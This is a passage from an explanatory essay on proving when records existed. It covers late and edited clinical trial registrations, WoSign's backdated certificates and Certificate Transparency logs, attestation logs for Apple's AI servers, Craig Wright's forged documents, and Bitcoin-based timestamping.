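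Some of the editors' objections were stronger. The Annals editors argued that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and for one Annals trial the team itself found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. The figure of 58 also comes from a strict test, because the team would send a letter over a single missing secondary outcome and counted each time of measurement as a separate outcome. The team did not try to show that any particular switch had changed a trial's conclusion.

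An earlier review that the team cites covered 27 studies and found that the median share of trials with a discrepancy in the primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the discrepancies, which favoured significant results in half the trials.

### Late entries and movable start dates

Two decades after the editors' announcement, many researchers still register trials late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 362 trials published in 12 journals of digestive and liver medicine between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, but only 249 (69% of all 362) on time. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that on-time registration rose from 52% of trials finishing in 2014 to 71% of those finishing in 2017.

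A late entry's value as evidence depends on what the researchers had seen when they made it. In a trial where nobody knows who received which treatment, an entry made a week after the first patient enrols probably loses little of that value. An entry made after the trial has ended may simply describe the results. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (2025) reports 39 COVID-19 trials that were registered late, 16 of them by no more than 30 days and 11 only after the study was complete. Outsiders can see when an entry was made but not when the researchers first looked at their data, so the rule uses the first patient's enrolment as a cautious substitute.

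Journals have not enforced even that consistently. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had sent to The BMJ between 2019 and 2021 without having registered them properly beforehand. Researchers had registered 146 of the trials late, by a median of 193 days, and had not registered 23 at all. The other seven were in registries that the ICMJE does not accept. Journals later published 155 of the 176, and 96 of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rule. Only about one paper in six disclosed the problem. Breaking the rule rarely prevented publication of these trials, but the study does not show how common late registration is, because its sample consists of trials that editors had already flagged.

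The BMJ's submission form asked authors whether they had registered their trial in advance. The same researchers found that, of 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes.

Researchers can also make a late registration look on time. The registry sets the registration date, but the researchers supply the trial's start date and can edit it. Checking whether a trial was registered on time therefore means comparing an externally recorded date with a self-reported one. Holst and Carlisle searched the histories of trials registered in 2015 for start dates that were originally before the registration date and were later changed to that date or a later one. They found 235 such trials, or 2% of the total. In 158 of these, the trial's researchers made the change after the trial had finished.

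Some of these edits may be honest corrections, and Holst and Carlisle have no evidence of intent. But 113 of the trials had a published paper, and none of those papers mentioned the change. Twelve stated that the researchers had registered in advance. All of these cases are visible in the registry's history but not on the current page. Holst and Carlisle had also registered their own study, predicting that the rate would exceed 5%, and they reported that it did not.

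### Vague entries and changed outcomes

Researchers can register a trial on time and still commit themselves to very little. De Angelis and colleagues complained in 2005 that some drug companies had entered phrases such as "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. Vague outcomes do more harm. If an entry gives the primary outcome as "pain" and the researchers use four questionnaires at each of five visits, they can choose from 20 results that all fit the entry. In cryptographic terms, the commitment is not binding, because the researchers can open it to 20 different messages.

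Researchers change the time of measurement more often than any other detail. Shang and colleagues could compare the primary outcome in the paper with the first registry entry for 285 trials, and found a discrepancy in 76 (27%). In 32 of these, the researchers had measured the outcome at a different time from the one they had registered. In 21, the registered primary outcome was missing from the paper altogether.

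The result of comparing a paper with its registry entry depends on which version of the entry the reader uses. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) covers 122 drug trials. The primary outcome changed between the first and last registry entries in 87 of them, but between the last entry and the paper in only 9. A reader who compared each paper with only the last entry would therefore conclude that nearly all the researchers had kept to their plans. Researchers working in a pandemic had good reasons to revise their plans, and a change made before anyone has seen the data doesn't invalidate the statistical analysis.

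The registration history shows when each change was made, so a reader can at least see whether it came before or after the trial ended. But someone has to compare the registration with the published results, and nobody is clearly responsible for doing so. The ICMJE's current recommendations make authors, not editors, responsible for explaining discrepancies between registry and journal results. A commitment gives little protection if nobody compares it with the result, and it may do harm if readers assume from the registration number that someone has checked.

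### A retracted paper about preregistration

Psychologists have adopted the same practice, called preregistration, in which they deposit a dated study plan before collecting or analysing the data. They adopted it partly because other laboratories had failed to reproduce many published findings. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that better methods could solve the problem. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering and repeating 16 new findings. UC Santa Barbara, which housed one of the laboratories, announced the success and named preregistration among the "gold standard" practices behind it. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director was one of the paper's authors, said that replications in earlier projects had found effects only about half the original size, and that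 the replications in this paper had done much better.

Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper in 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice. The researchers had said that they preregistered the measures and analyses supporting the claim in the retracted paper's title, but they had not. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", which preregistration is meant to prevent.

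The reviewers therefore missed a false claim of preregistration in a paper on good scientific practice, written by some of the people best placed to know what preregistration requires. The paper was retracted only after two outside researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, submitted a critique. The investigation that followed took more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University. By the end of the investigation, the paper had been in print for about ten months.

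## Backdated web certificates and public certificate logs

A trial registry dates each entry it receives, so researchers cannot choose the registration date. But the companies that vouch for the identity of websites date their own certificates.

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends it a web certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's domain name to a public encryption key. A company called a certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers accept certificates only from CAs that the browser's maker trusts. According to Mozilla's 2016 document *WoSign and StartCom*, the CA picks each certificate's start and expiry dates, and nothing in the cryptography forces the start date to match the day of signing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote the document to make its case against two CAs that had used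 this freedom to get around a ban.

### A ban that relied on the CA's own date

A CA signs a hash of the certificate, and for years many CAs computed that hash with SHA-1. By 2014 cryptographers no longer considered SHA-1 safe. If an attacker could make two certificates with the same hash, the CA's signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the fraudulent one. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on rules, therefore forbade CAs to issue SHA-1 certificates from January 1, 2016. Certificates issued before that day stayed valid, so browsers enforced the rule by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. A CA could get past this check by putting a December 2015 start date on a certificate it signed in January 2016.

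Some customers badly wanted SHA-1 certificates because their old equipment could not handle the newer hash function. In February 2016 the payment processor WorldPay asked for an exception covering eight certificates, and the browser makers reluctantly agreed after a public discussion. Mozilla concluded that the Chinese CA WoSign and the Israeli CA StartCom, which WoSign had bought without disclosing it, had been issuing SHA-1 certificates without asking anyone.

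The first clues to the backdating were the certificates' start dates and times. WoSign's staff seemed to approve one type of SHA-1 certificate by hand, because the start dates almost always fell on Chinese working days and the start times fell within working hours, with a dip at lunch. But 62 certificates of this type were dated Sunday, December 20, 2015, with start times spread over all 24 hours. Two of the 62 came from an experiment in July 2016, when a researcher changed a setting in a request to StartCom's automated service and unexpectedly received SHA-1 certificates from WoSign dated the previous December.

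Six of the 62 provided much stronger evidence. They were "extended validation" certificates, which Chrome would display as such only if a public certificate log had recorded them. WoSign had therefore sent their details to a log and copied the log's reply, a signed statement of the time, into each certificate before signing it. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the certificate for my.xbniao.com had a start date of December 20 but contained a log statement dated January 18. WoSign could not have known the log's signature before the log produced it, so WoSign must have signed the finished certificate on January 18 or later.

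This is a proof of posteriority, like the newspaper in the hostage's photograph. The two dates were 10 to 28 days apart for the six certificates. WoSign had issued 898 extended validation certificates with such statements, and the gap did not exceed 51 hours in any of the others. Three of the six statements were dated December 31, 2015, so those three proved that the start date was false but not that WoSign had broken the ban.

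A log entry that nobody copies into the certificate proves much less. On June 7, 2016, an old SHA-1 certificate belonging to Tyro, an Australian payment processor, expired. The next day a public log recorded a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, issued by StartCom and dated December 20, 2015. The entry proves that the certificate existed by June 8, but doesn't rule out that StartCom made it in December. Mozilla had to use other evidence to argue that the certificate was backdated. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on December 20, Tyro normally bought from other CAs, and the certificate mixed features of StartCom's old and new systems in a way that Mozilla had seen in only one other certificate, also Tyro's.

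WoSign at first admitted only what outsiders could demonstrate. It conceded that it should not have issued the six certificates with log statements or the two from the researcher's experiment. It blamed delays and software bugs for the six and insisted that all the others dated from 2015. On October 7, Markham (2016), who led Mozilla's investigation, reported in *WoSign* that the company now admitted issuing 64 backdated certificates, some deliberately and some through bugs. These included the Tyro certificates, which WoSign's chief executive had approved. The company said it would relieve him of his duties.

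The browser makers wanted to stop trusting new certificates from the two CAs without breaking every website that already had one. This required them to tell new certificates from old, which was difficult because the CAs had been falsifying start dates (Ristic, 2017). Under Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Firefox would reject certificates with a start date after October 21, 2016. Mozilla knew the CAs could backdate again, so it threatened to remove all trust in them immediately and permanently if anyone found that they had.

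Apple initially relied on public log dates instead. According to Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS*, its products would accept existing certificates from one of WoSign's signing keys only if public logs had received them by September 19, 2016. WoSign could not add certificates to that set by backdating them. For its later, wider block on both CAs, Apple used the certificates' start dates.

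Google combined the two methods. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, announced that Chrome would use the October 21 cut-off and would accept older certificates only if they met Chrome's logging rules or belonged to a known customer. These exceptions were temporary, and according to Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017), Chrome 61 would reject every certificate the two CAs had issued.

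### What a certificate log promises

The logs that exposed WoSign had been built for a different problem. A browser will accept a certificate for any site from any CA it trusts, so a site's owner may never learn that a CA he has not dealt with has issued one in his name. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued themselves certificates for other people's websites. According to the project timeline on transparency.dev, there were more than 500 fake certificates, and attackers used them to intercept traffic from Iran.

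Google responded by publishing the certificates. It launched the first log in March 2013, and that June its engineers set out the design, called Certificate Transparency, in a document of the same name (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). *Certificate Transparency* describes a public list to which the operator can only add. Anyone can read the list and detect whether the operator has removed or altered an entry. The bank, or a company it pays, watches the log for certificates that the bank did not request, since the log does not check whether a certificate is genuine.

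The process has five steps.

1. The CA prepares a "precertificate", which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to one or more logs.
2. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which states the time and promises to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
3. The CA copies the SCTs into the real certificate and signs it.
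4. The log adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The result is called a signed tree head.
5. Monitors download the new entries, rebuild the tree and check that they get the same root.

An SCT is only a log's promise to include a certificate, so a browser that accepts one is relying on the log to do so. An auditor can check later by requesting an inclusion proof from the log. But a browser that requested a proof for every certificate would reveal to the log which sites its user visits. Laurie and colleagues suggest that the browser could instead ask a trusted auditor, or request proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time.

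The merge delay also limits how far a dishonest log can backdate. Suppose that in June a log signs an SCT dated in March. Every tree head from shortly after that date should then include the certificate. But monitors saved the April and May tree heads in those months, and the log cannot produce an inclusion proof for any of them. A false date within the merge delay would escape this check. Surety's timestamps have a similar gap between one Sunday newspaper and the next.

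If unlogged certificates are useless, a certificate log can also show more than a newspaper notice about how many documents a generator has made. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says that Chrome has required logging for extended validation certificates since 2015 and for most public certificates since 2018. Under a Chrome policy dated June 15, 2026, CAs must log the precertificate for every web server certificate. DigiCert, a large American CA, announced that it would log even its test certificates from June 1. A CA could still use a secretly issued certificate against software that does not check for SCTs.

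### A consistency proof from three entries to seven

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the tree. To show that today's tree still contains everything that was in yesterday's, a log provides a separate consistency proof, which connects the old root to the new one.

Suppose that a log has three entries, with hashes h₁, h₂ and h₃. The first two form a pair, and the third waits alone until it has a partner:

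p₁ = H(h₁, h₂)

R₃ = H(p₁, h₃)

A monitor saves the root R₃. By the next day the log has four more entries, and the tree looks like this:

p₂ = H(h₃, h₄), p₃ = H(h₅, h₆)

q₁ = H(p₁, p₂), q₂ = H(p₃, h₇)

R₇ = H(q₁, q₂)

The log now announces R₇. To prove that it has kept the first three entries, it sends the monitor four hashes: h₃, h₄, p₁ and q₂. The monitor first rebuilds the old root from two of them:

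H(p₁, h₃) = R₃

If this matches the saved root, p₁ and h₃ are genuine parts of the old tree. The monitor then uses the same two values, with the other two hashes, to build the new root:

H(h₃, h₄) = p₂, H(p₁, p₂) = q₁, H(q₁, q₂) = R₇

If both results match, the new tree begins with the same three entries in the same order. A log that had replaced the second entry overnight would have a different p₁ in its new tree and would need a hash collision to pass both checks.

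The monitor does not need the entries themselves for this. The proof for a tree of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, that is at most 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or just under a kilobyte. The actual standard also gives entries and internal nodes different prefixes, so that nobody can pass off an internal hash as an entry.

### Showing different logs to different people

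A log's operator can pass every consistency check and still deceive readers by keeping two trees and showing them to different people. This is called a split view. Suppose an attacker controls both a CA and a log and wants to intercept a woman's connection to her bank. He adds the fake certificate to one tree, which he shows only to her, and shows the bank the other tree. Both trees only ever grow, so she and the bank each get valid consistency proofs and have no reason to suspect the log.

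Anyone who compares the two versions can detect the fraud. If the log has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it misbehaved, and it can't deny having made them. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted all the users of a log to exchange the tree heads they had seen, which they called gossip, but they left the method for a later document. Gossip is hard to arrange because the woman and the bank must reach each other through a channel that the attacker does not control, and an attacker who can intercept her banking can probably block her gossip too.

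Witness co-signing avoids this by comparing the versions before anyone relies on them. A witness is an independent server that stores the last tree head it accepted from each log. The log sends each new tree head to the witness, with a consistency proof from the old one, and the witness adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Users reject any tree head without enough witness signatures, and they can check those signatures without contacting anyone.

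How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and users require signatures from w of them. A log that maintains two conflicting trees needs w signatures on each, or 2w in all. An honest witness will sign only one of the two, while a dishonest one will sign both. The log therefore needs at least

2w − n

dishonest witnesses. With ten witnesses and a requirement of seven signatures, a split view takes four dishonest witnesses. With a requirement of five it takes none, because the log can show one tree to half of the witnesses and the other tree to the rest.

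Witnesses do not read the entries. Slides from a meeting of the IETF (2024), the Internet standards body, distinguish them from auditors, who validate the log's structure, and monitors, who look for entries under their own names. Witnessing does not reduce the damage from a fake certificate if the bank never checks the log. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that users can trust that someone will catch misconduct only as long as a person able to recognise it eventually checks.

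Witnessing is still at an early stage. The developers have agreed on a common format for tree heads and a protocol for collecting signatures, according to transparency.dev. They have also built ArmoredWitness, a small device that transparency.dev says volunteers around the world can plug in and maintain. But many of the available witnesses are for experiments. Google warns developers not to rely on its development witnesses for any reason, since it may reset or withdraw them without notice. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs", although the company plans to keep that witness running. IPng Networks offers testing and staging witnesses, and its *Certificate Transparency* promises support for the testing one until December 2029.

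Ordinary web users do not yet benefit much from this. Encryption Consulting says that browsers still implement the 2013 design, which has SCTs and gossip but no witness signatures. Users' main protection is that Chrome requires SCTs from more than one log, so an attacker has to corrupt several.

### How logs have failed

WoSign also ran a certificate log. In December 2017 someone reported that WoSign had promised more than a year earlier to add a certificate to this log and had never done so. According to *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (O'Brien, 2018), Chrome's team then found at least 18 such broken promises. The operator, by then called WoTrus, could not say how extensive the problem was or show that it had fixed it, and Chrome stopped accepting new SCTs from the log in February 2018. Certificates that already contained its SCTs kept working because they also had SCTs from Google's logs.

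Many log failures are broken promises of this kind. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer, whose company monitors certificate logs, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. The list includes six logs that never added a certificate they had promised to add and five that added certificates too late. In four cases, a log signed tree heads that contradicted each other, which looks like a split view to an outside observer. Ayer attributes at least three of these to mistakes. In 2016 an operator used a real log's key for a test log, in 2017 another botched a recovery, and in 2020 a third connected a test log to the live system.

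An outsider often cannot tell such an accident from an attack. Chrome therefore responds to nearly every incident as if the operator had misbehaved on purpose, and can do so because each certificate has SCTs from several logs, according to its notice *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. Even hardware faults can end a log. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes how a single flipped bit, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, made DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log unusable, though web users did not notice.

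Two logs failed in 2025. One was Yeti 2025, a DigiCert log that had had problems since at least April. In the discussion *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), Joe DeBlasio warned that closing it immediately would leave DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year, and that a replacement would take about 100 days to approve. In July, Ibarra Lopez announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (2025) that the log had unrecoverable errors and that Chrome would retire it. The other was a new log run by IPng Networks. A software bug put incorrect data into two of its entries, and IPng Networks retired it on September 8, about two weeks after launching the series it belonged to.

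The 2013 design makes some of these failures more likely because a log can issue SCTs faster than it can add the entries to its tree. Ayer recommends that a log return an SCT only after it has signed and stored the tree head containing the entry. Newer logs do something close to this. According to Let's Encrypt (2025), a CA that also operates logs, these logs hold each submission briefly until they have added it to the tree, so the SCT can state the entry's position and there is no merge delay. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and better protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

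Certificate logs are also less permanent than a newspaper in a library. Operators usually divide them by certificate expiry date and close each part when its certificates have expired. In January 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down the 2025 part of its older log and keep its newer 2025 logs readable until at least the end of February. Anyone who wants to use an entry as evidence ten years later will need a saved copy and the signed tree head that covers it.

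### Logs for AI services and model files

The same design can show which software an AI service runs. An iPhone can send requests that are too demanding for its own chip to Apple servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that nobody but the user can read the data in those requests, not even Apple. The user cannot inspect the servers to check this, so Apple publishes a hash of every production version of the server software in a transparency log.

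The log would be of little use if the servers could run unlisted software. Apple, quoted in Willison (2024), says that phones will send data only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they are running publicly listed software. In this proof, called attestation, the server's hardware hashes the software as it starts and signs the result. The phone refuses to send anything if the hash is not on the list. Users' devices will reject any version Apple leaves out of the log, just as they reject certificates a CA leaves out, so Apple and the CA have the same reason to log everything.

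The hash works as a commitment until Apple releases the software. According to Apple's text, as reposted on ComputerBase, the release happens within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if the relevant software updates are already available. Researchers can then check that the software matches the hash. They can also use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency and run a release on a Mac.

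They still have to take several things on trust:

- **The hardware.** Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. A stolen signing key, or a chip built to lie, could vouch for software that is not running.
- **The time before release.** Phones may rely on a version that outsiders cannot yet inspect. If it turns out to leak data, the log will show that Apple listed it but will not undo the leak.
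- **The meaning of the code.** MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple released source code for only some components. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, in which it is harder to find a deliberate flaw.
- **A single version of the log.** Apple could show one phone a different list unless people outside the company compare what they see.

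The first of these matters more now that other companies are involved. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it is working with Google and NVIDIA to run some of its AI workloads on Google Cloud, the first time it has extended the system to data centres it does not own.

A developer can log the model in the same way, by hashing the files that hold its parameters, signing the hash and entering it in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the files are the ones the developer logged, and that they existed by the date of the entry. Neither the signature nor the log entry shows how the developer trained the model or whether it is safe to use. Customers who use the model only through a company's website have no files to hash, so the log entry is useful to them only if the company's servers can also attest to which model they have loaded.

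## Bitcoin as a public clock and the backdated documents of Craig Wright

On October 31, 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the paper describing Bitcoin. Craig Wright, an Australian IT security specialist, claims he is Nakamoto. In 2021 an industry group called the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) sued in the High Court of England and Wales to establish that he is not. After a trial in early 2024, Mellor (2024), the judge in *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright*, ruled that Wright had neither written the paper nor created Bitcoin, and had forged documents "on a grand scale" to support his claim. The judge examined the forgeries in about 40 sections of the High Court's *COPA v Wright Judgment Appendix* (2024) and upheld every allegation.

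### Documents that Wright dated himself

In an April 2019 interview, Wright promised to produce a bank statement showing that he had paid for bitcoin.org, the web address where Nakamoto released the paper. The bank keeps its own records, he said, "so I can't fundamentally change them". Two months later he emailed a colleague two screenshots of bank records with a payment dated August 30, 2008. The screenshots came from Wright, not the bank, and showed web software released in 2018. The bank's website also displayed transactions for no more than two years. Wright eventually admitted that the records were fake, but said that an anonymous Reddit user had sent them to his lawyer, who had since died. The judge found that Wright had forged them.

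Other documents failed in the same way. Wright controlled the dates inside them, but they also depended on things he did not control:

- **An email dated March 12, 2008**, in which Wright asks a friend, David Kleiman, to help edit a paper. Anyone who holds a stored email can edit its date and text. The sender's address used the domain information-defense.com, which did not exist until January 23, 2009.
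- **A dissertation proposal with 2007 dates in its file properties.** The file referred to fonts released in 2012 or later. It also contained a hidden timestamp from Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, for August 18, 2019. Wright posted a copy online two hours after that time.
- **The supposed source files of the Bitcoin paper.** Wright said that he had written the paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and kept the files on Overleaf, an online editor. Overleaf's log showed that he created the main file, blank, on November 19, 2023, and edited it at least 211 times by December 1. The files also needed LaTeX software that did not exist in 2009. Experts for both sides agreed that Nakamoto had used a different program, OpenOffice.

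The domain, the fonts and the log all provide proof of posteriority, which Wright left in the documents by accident and a more careful forger would have left less of. After COPA's forensic expert reported on his first set of documents, Wright produced new ones, nearly all in formats that record little or nothing about a file's history. COPA argued that he had chosen these formats to give the experts less to examine. Most of the new files came from a copy of a hard drive that he said dated from October 31, 2007. The expert found that the dates on 71 of them were consistent with someone copying them while the computer's clock was set back to that day, and both sides' experts agreed that someone had edited the drive copy in September 2023.

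The outside evidence was less decisive for a page of handwritten minutes dated August 2007. Wright had written them on a printed notepad, and the manufacturer traced the matching design to a proof from November 2009. But on the last day of the trial, his lawyers produced an archived shop page that suggested the pad was on sale by July 2009. The judge gave Wright the benefit of the doubt and assumed he could have had one in 2008. He wrote that it might have been unsafe to find the minutes forged if he had considered them in isolation, and he based his finding of forgery on their implausible content and on Wright's other forgeries. Nobody had recorded the pad's launch to settle a later dispute, so the evidence for its date was incomplete.

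Wright had no proof of priority. He could have shown that he had the text before the public did if he had put a hash of a draft into Surety's newspaper notice before October 31, 2008. Mellor thought that the real Nakamoto could also have proved himself by moving coins from Bitcoin's earliest blocks. Wright objected, correctly, that a signature shows only who holds a key, but he adopted this position after failing to produce a valid signature in public. Mellor also reasoned that the real Nakamoto would have had no need to backdate documents or change a computer's clock, so the forgeries counted against Wright's claim.

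### How Bitcoin dates a file

Bitcoin, which Wright claimed to have invented, can provide timestamps that are hard to backdate. Its ledger consists of blocks of transactions. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the hash of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions, and a time. A file's owner can date the file by putting its hash into a transaction.

Todd, a Bitcoin developer, illustrates this with a file that contains only the words "Hello World!". A hash of the file appears in a Bitcoin transaction. Eleven more hashes, one for each layer of the tree, lead from that transaction to the header of block 358,391, which is timestamped 15:41:18 UTC on May 28, 2015. Changing one letter of the file would change its hash, and therefore the transaction, the tree's root and the header. The file must therefore have existed before the header.

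A forger who wants an earlier date has to put his document's hash into an old Bitcoin block, which takes a lot of computation. A block's header is valid only if its hash, read as a number, is below a target. Miners, the computers that produce blocks, can find such a header only by trying huge numbers of variations. Because each header contains the previous header's hash, a forger who changes an old block must redo this work for that block and every later one. Other miners keep adding blocks while he does this, and Bitcoin's users follow whichever valid chain took the most work.

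Suppose that a forger controls a share f of all mining power and wants to insert a hash d years in the past. He starts d years of work behind. Each year he adds f and the others add 1 − f, so he gains 2f − 1 on them. If total mining power stays constant, he will catch up after

T = d / (2f − 1)

years. With 60% of all mining power, he would need about five years to backdate a file by one year. With less than half, he falls further behind on average and can catch up only by luck. His chance of ever making up a deficit of z blocks is then

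(f / (1 − f))^z

A forger with 10% of the network's computing power who is six blocks (about an hour) behind has a 1 in 531,441 chance of catching up. Bitcoin Magazine points out that many users would notice the chain being rewritten and might act to prevent it.

The time in the header is less reliable than the order of the blocks, because the miner who makes a block also writes its time. Computers on the network reject a block if its time is not later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times, or if it is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. The median is usually about an hour old, so one dishonest miner can date a block roughly an hour too early or two hours too late. Todd estimates that block times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of miners cheat, and almost certainly to within a day. This would be precise enough to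 date any of Wright's documents, but not to check a trader's claim to have written a prediction ten minutes before a price moved.

### OpenTimestamps

Making a separate transaction for every file would be slow and expensive. Todd's OpenTimestamps, a free system, covers any number of files with one transaction. The user's software hashes the file's hash together with a random value and sends the result to an aggregation server, which therefore never receives the hash of the file itself. The aggregation server combines everything it receives within one second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server. The calendar server's operator promises to get the root into a Bitcoin transaction within a reasonable time and to publish the rest of the proof.

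The user gets a receipt in about a second, but Bitcoin will not confirm the timestamp for a few hours. Until then, the receipt is only a promise, like the signed timestamp that a certificate log returns before it adds an entry. If the calendar server disappears before the user has downloaded the full proof, the timestamp may be lost. The software uses two calendars by default to reduce this risk.

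A user who has the full proof no longer needs the server. Anyone with the file, the proof and a copy of Bitcoin's block headers can redo the hashes and check that they lead to the right header. The operators of OpenTimestamps can lose a user's proof or go out of business, but unlike a timestamp authority, they cannot backdate a file.

One of Todd's examples is a company whose servers have been broken into. If the company knows which night the break-in happened, timestamps from before then show which records already existed in their present form, and auditors can concentrate on the others. Later timestamps do not help, because the intruder could have altered a record before the company stamped it.

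Dozens of companies were using the system by 2024, according to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. Fassbender's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, a draft specification from September 2026, proposes combining the system with transparency logs so that a reader could check an entry's date without contacting the service that stamped it.

### Stamping the Internet Archive

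The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps old copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, and these copies can expose a backdated document. Wright once produced a message signed with an encryption key that was supposedly Nakamoto's. Todd reports in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* that the key did not match the one in the Wayback Machine's January 2011 copy of bitcoin.org. But this evidence depends on the Archive's honesty and security. Todd published doctored screenshots of Archive pages that seemed to show that he himself was Nakamoto, and noted that an Archive administrator who was bribed or threatened could put such pages in the Archive itself.

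In May 2017 Todd timestamped about 750 million of the Archive's files with a single Bitcoin transaction. He did not have to download the files, because the Archive already publishes their hashes. He collected the hashes with about sixty lines of code, built a Merkle tree from them and put its root in the transaction. Some other services were using at least one transaction per file, which Todd estimated would have cost $116 million in fees. With a single tree, a proof of about 30 hashes links each file to the root.

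The timestamps show only that the files existed by May 2017. If the Archive lists a file as uploaded in 2008, a reader still has to trust the Archive for the nine years before the timestamp. An administrator who replaced the file after May 2017 could not give the replacement a matching timestamp.

The strongest hash the Archive published was SHA-1, for which researchers had already found a collision. Todd argues that this does not matter, because a forger would have to find a new file that matches an existing hash, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-1. He is right about someone who tampers with another person's file, but a person who uploads a file can prepare two versions with the same hash beforehand, as Stevens and his colleagues did with their twelve election forecasts. The timestamp will then fit both versions.

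Coverage was also incomplete. Todd found that he had left out one entire year and parts of two others, and some files lacked the date field he had used to find them. The Archive stores the Wayback Machine's web pages in large bundles, and Todd stamped the bundles rather than the individual pages. Much of this material is not public, so outsiders cannot check it against the timestamps. The January 2011 copy of bitcoin.org therefore had no convenient timestamp of its own.

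People could look up the proofs on a website, but it later went offline and was still down more than five years afterwards. The root remains in Bitcoin, but to prove anything about her file, an owner also needs the hashes that connect the file to the root. Unless she or someone else saved them, she would have to rebuild the tree from the hashes of the other files.

### Showing that data is recent

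Bitcoin's first block contains a proof of posteriority. Nakamoto included in it a headline from the London newspaper The Times, "Chancellor on brink of second bailout for banks", with the date January 3, 2009. createIT, a software company, interprets the headline as a comment on the instability of banks. It also proves that Nakamoto finished the block only after the headline became known, which was on January 3 or perhaps the evening before.

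Anyone can copy an old newspaper, so the headline sets only the earliest date Nakamoto could have made the first block. The latest possible date comes from the software, which he uploaded to a public hosting site on January 8 with that block built into it. Together, the newspaper and the upload place the block within about five days.

The earlier limit mattered to other users because if Nakamoto had mined in private for a year before the launch, he could have started with a large stock of coins. Proof that something existed by a certain date does not rule out this kind of secret head start. Todd considers a buyer who wonders whether the creators of a currency called ByteCoin invented its two-year history. Even genuine timestamps from two years earlier would not resolve the buyer's doubt, because the creators could have spent those years timestamping things that the public never saw.

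A randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule, which can date a file more precisely than a newspaper can. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its beacon to release a 512-bit number every minute. If a file contains the number for 14:05, someone finished the file at 14:05 or later, unless NIST revealed the number early. Drand does not depend on one institution because a group of companies and universities produces each number jointly, as often as every three seconds. Nobody can compute a number in advance unless enough members collude.

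Both beacons can show only the earliest date a file could have been created. A forger working in 2026 can insert a number from 2020, because the old numbers remain public. The beacons do not accept data from users, so they cannot show that a file existed by a certain time.

Bitcoin can set both limits on when a file was made, as in the rental-car example, because the file can contain one block's hash and have its own hash recorded in a later block. The order of the two blocks is certain even if the miners wrote inaccurate times, but the limits in clock time are only as accurate as the block times.

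### A proposal to timestamp everything

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum proposed timestamping all public content before AI-generated forgeries improved further. He expected forgery to advance faster than its detection, until people had to doubt almost everything. If someone timestamps a photograph in 2023 and a court examines it in 2040, the court can rule out every forgery method invented after 2023, while its experts can use the detection methods of 2040. The timestamp therefore becomes more valuable as forgery and detection improve.

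He suggested starting with the Internet Archive and publishing the root of a Merkle tree on several public ledgers. For 780 billion items, with 32 bytes per hash and twice that space to produce proofs quickly, he calculated

2 × 32 × 7.8 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^13 bytes

or 50 terabytes. Hard drives of that capacity cost a few hundred dollars, and he estimated the whole project at less than $100,000 a year.

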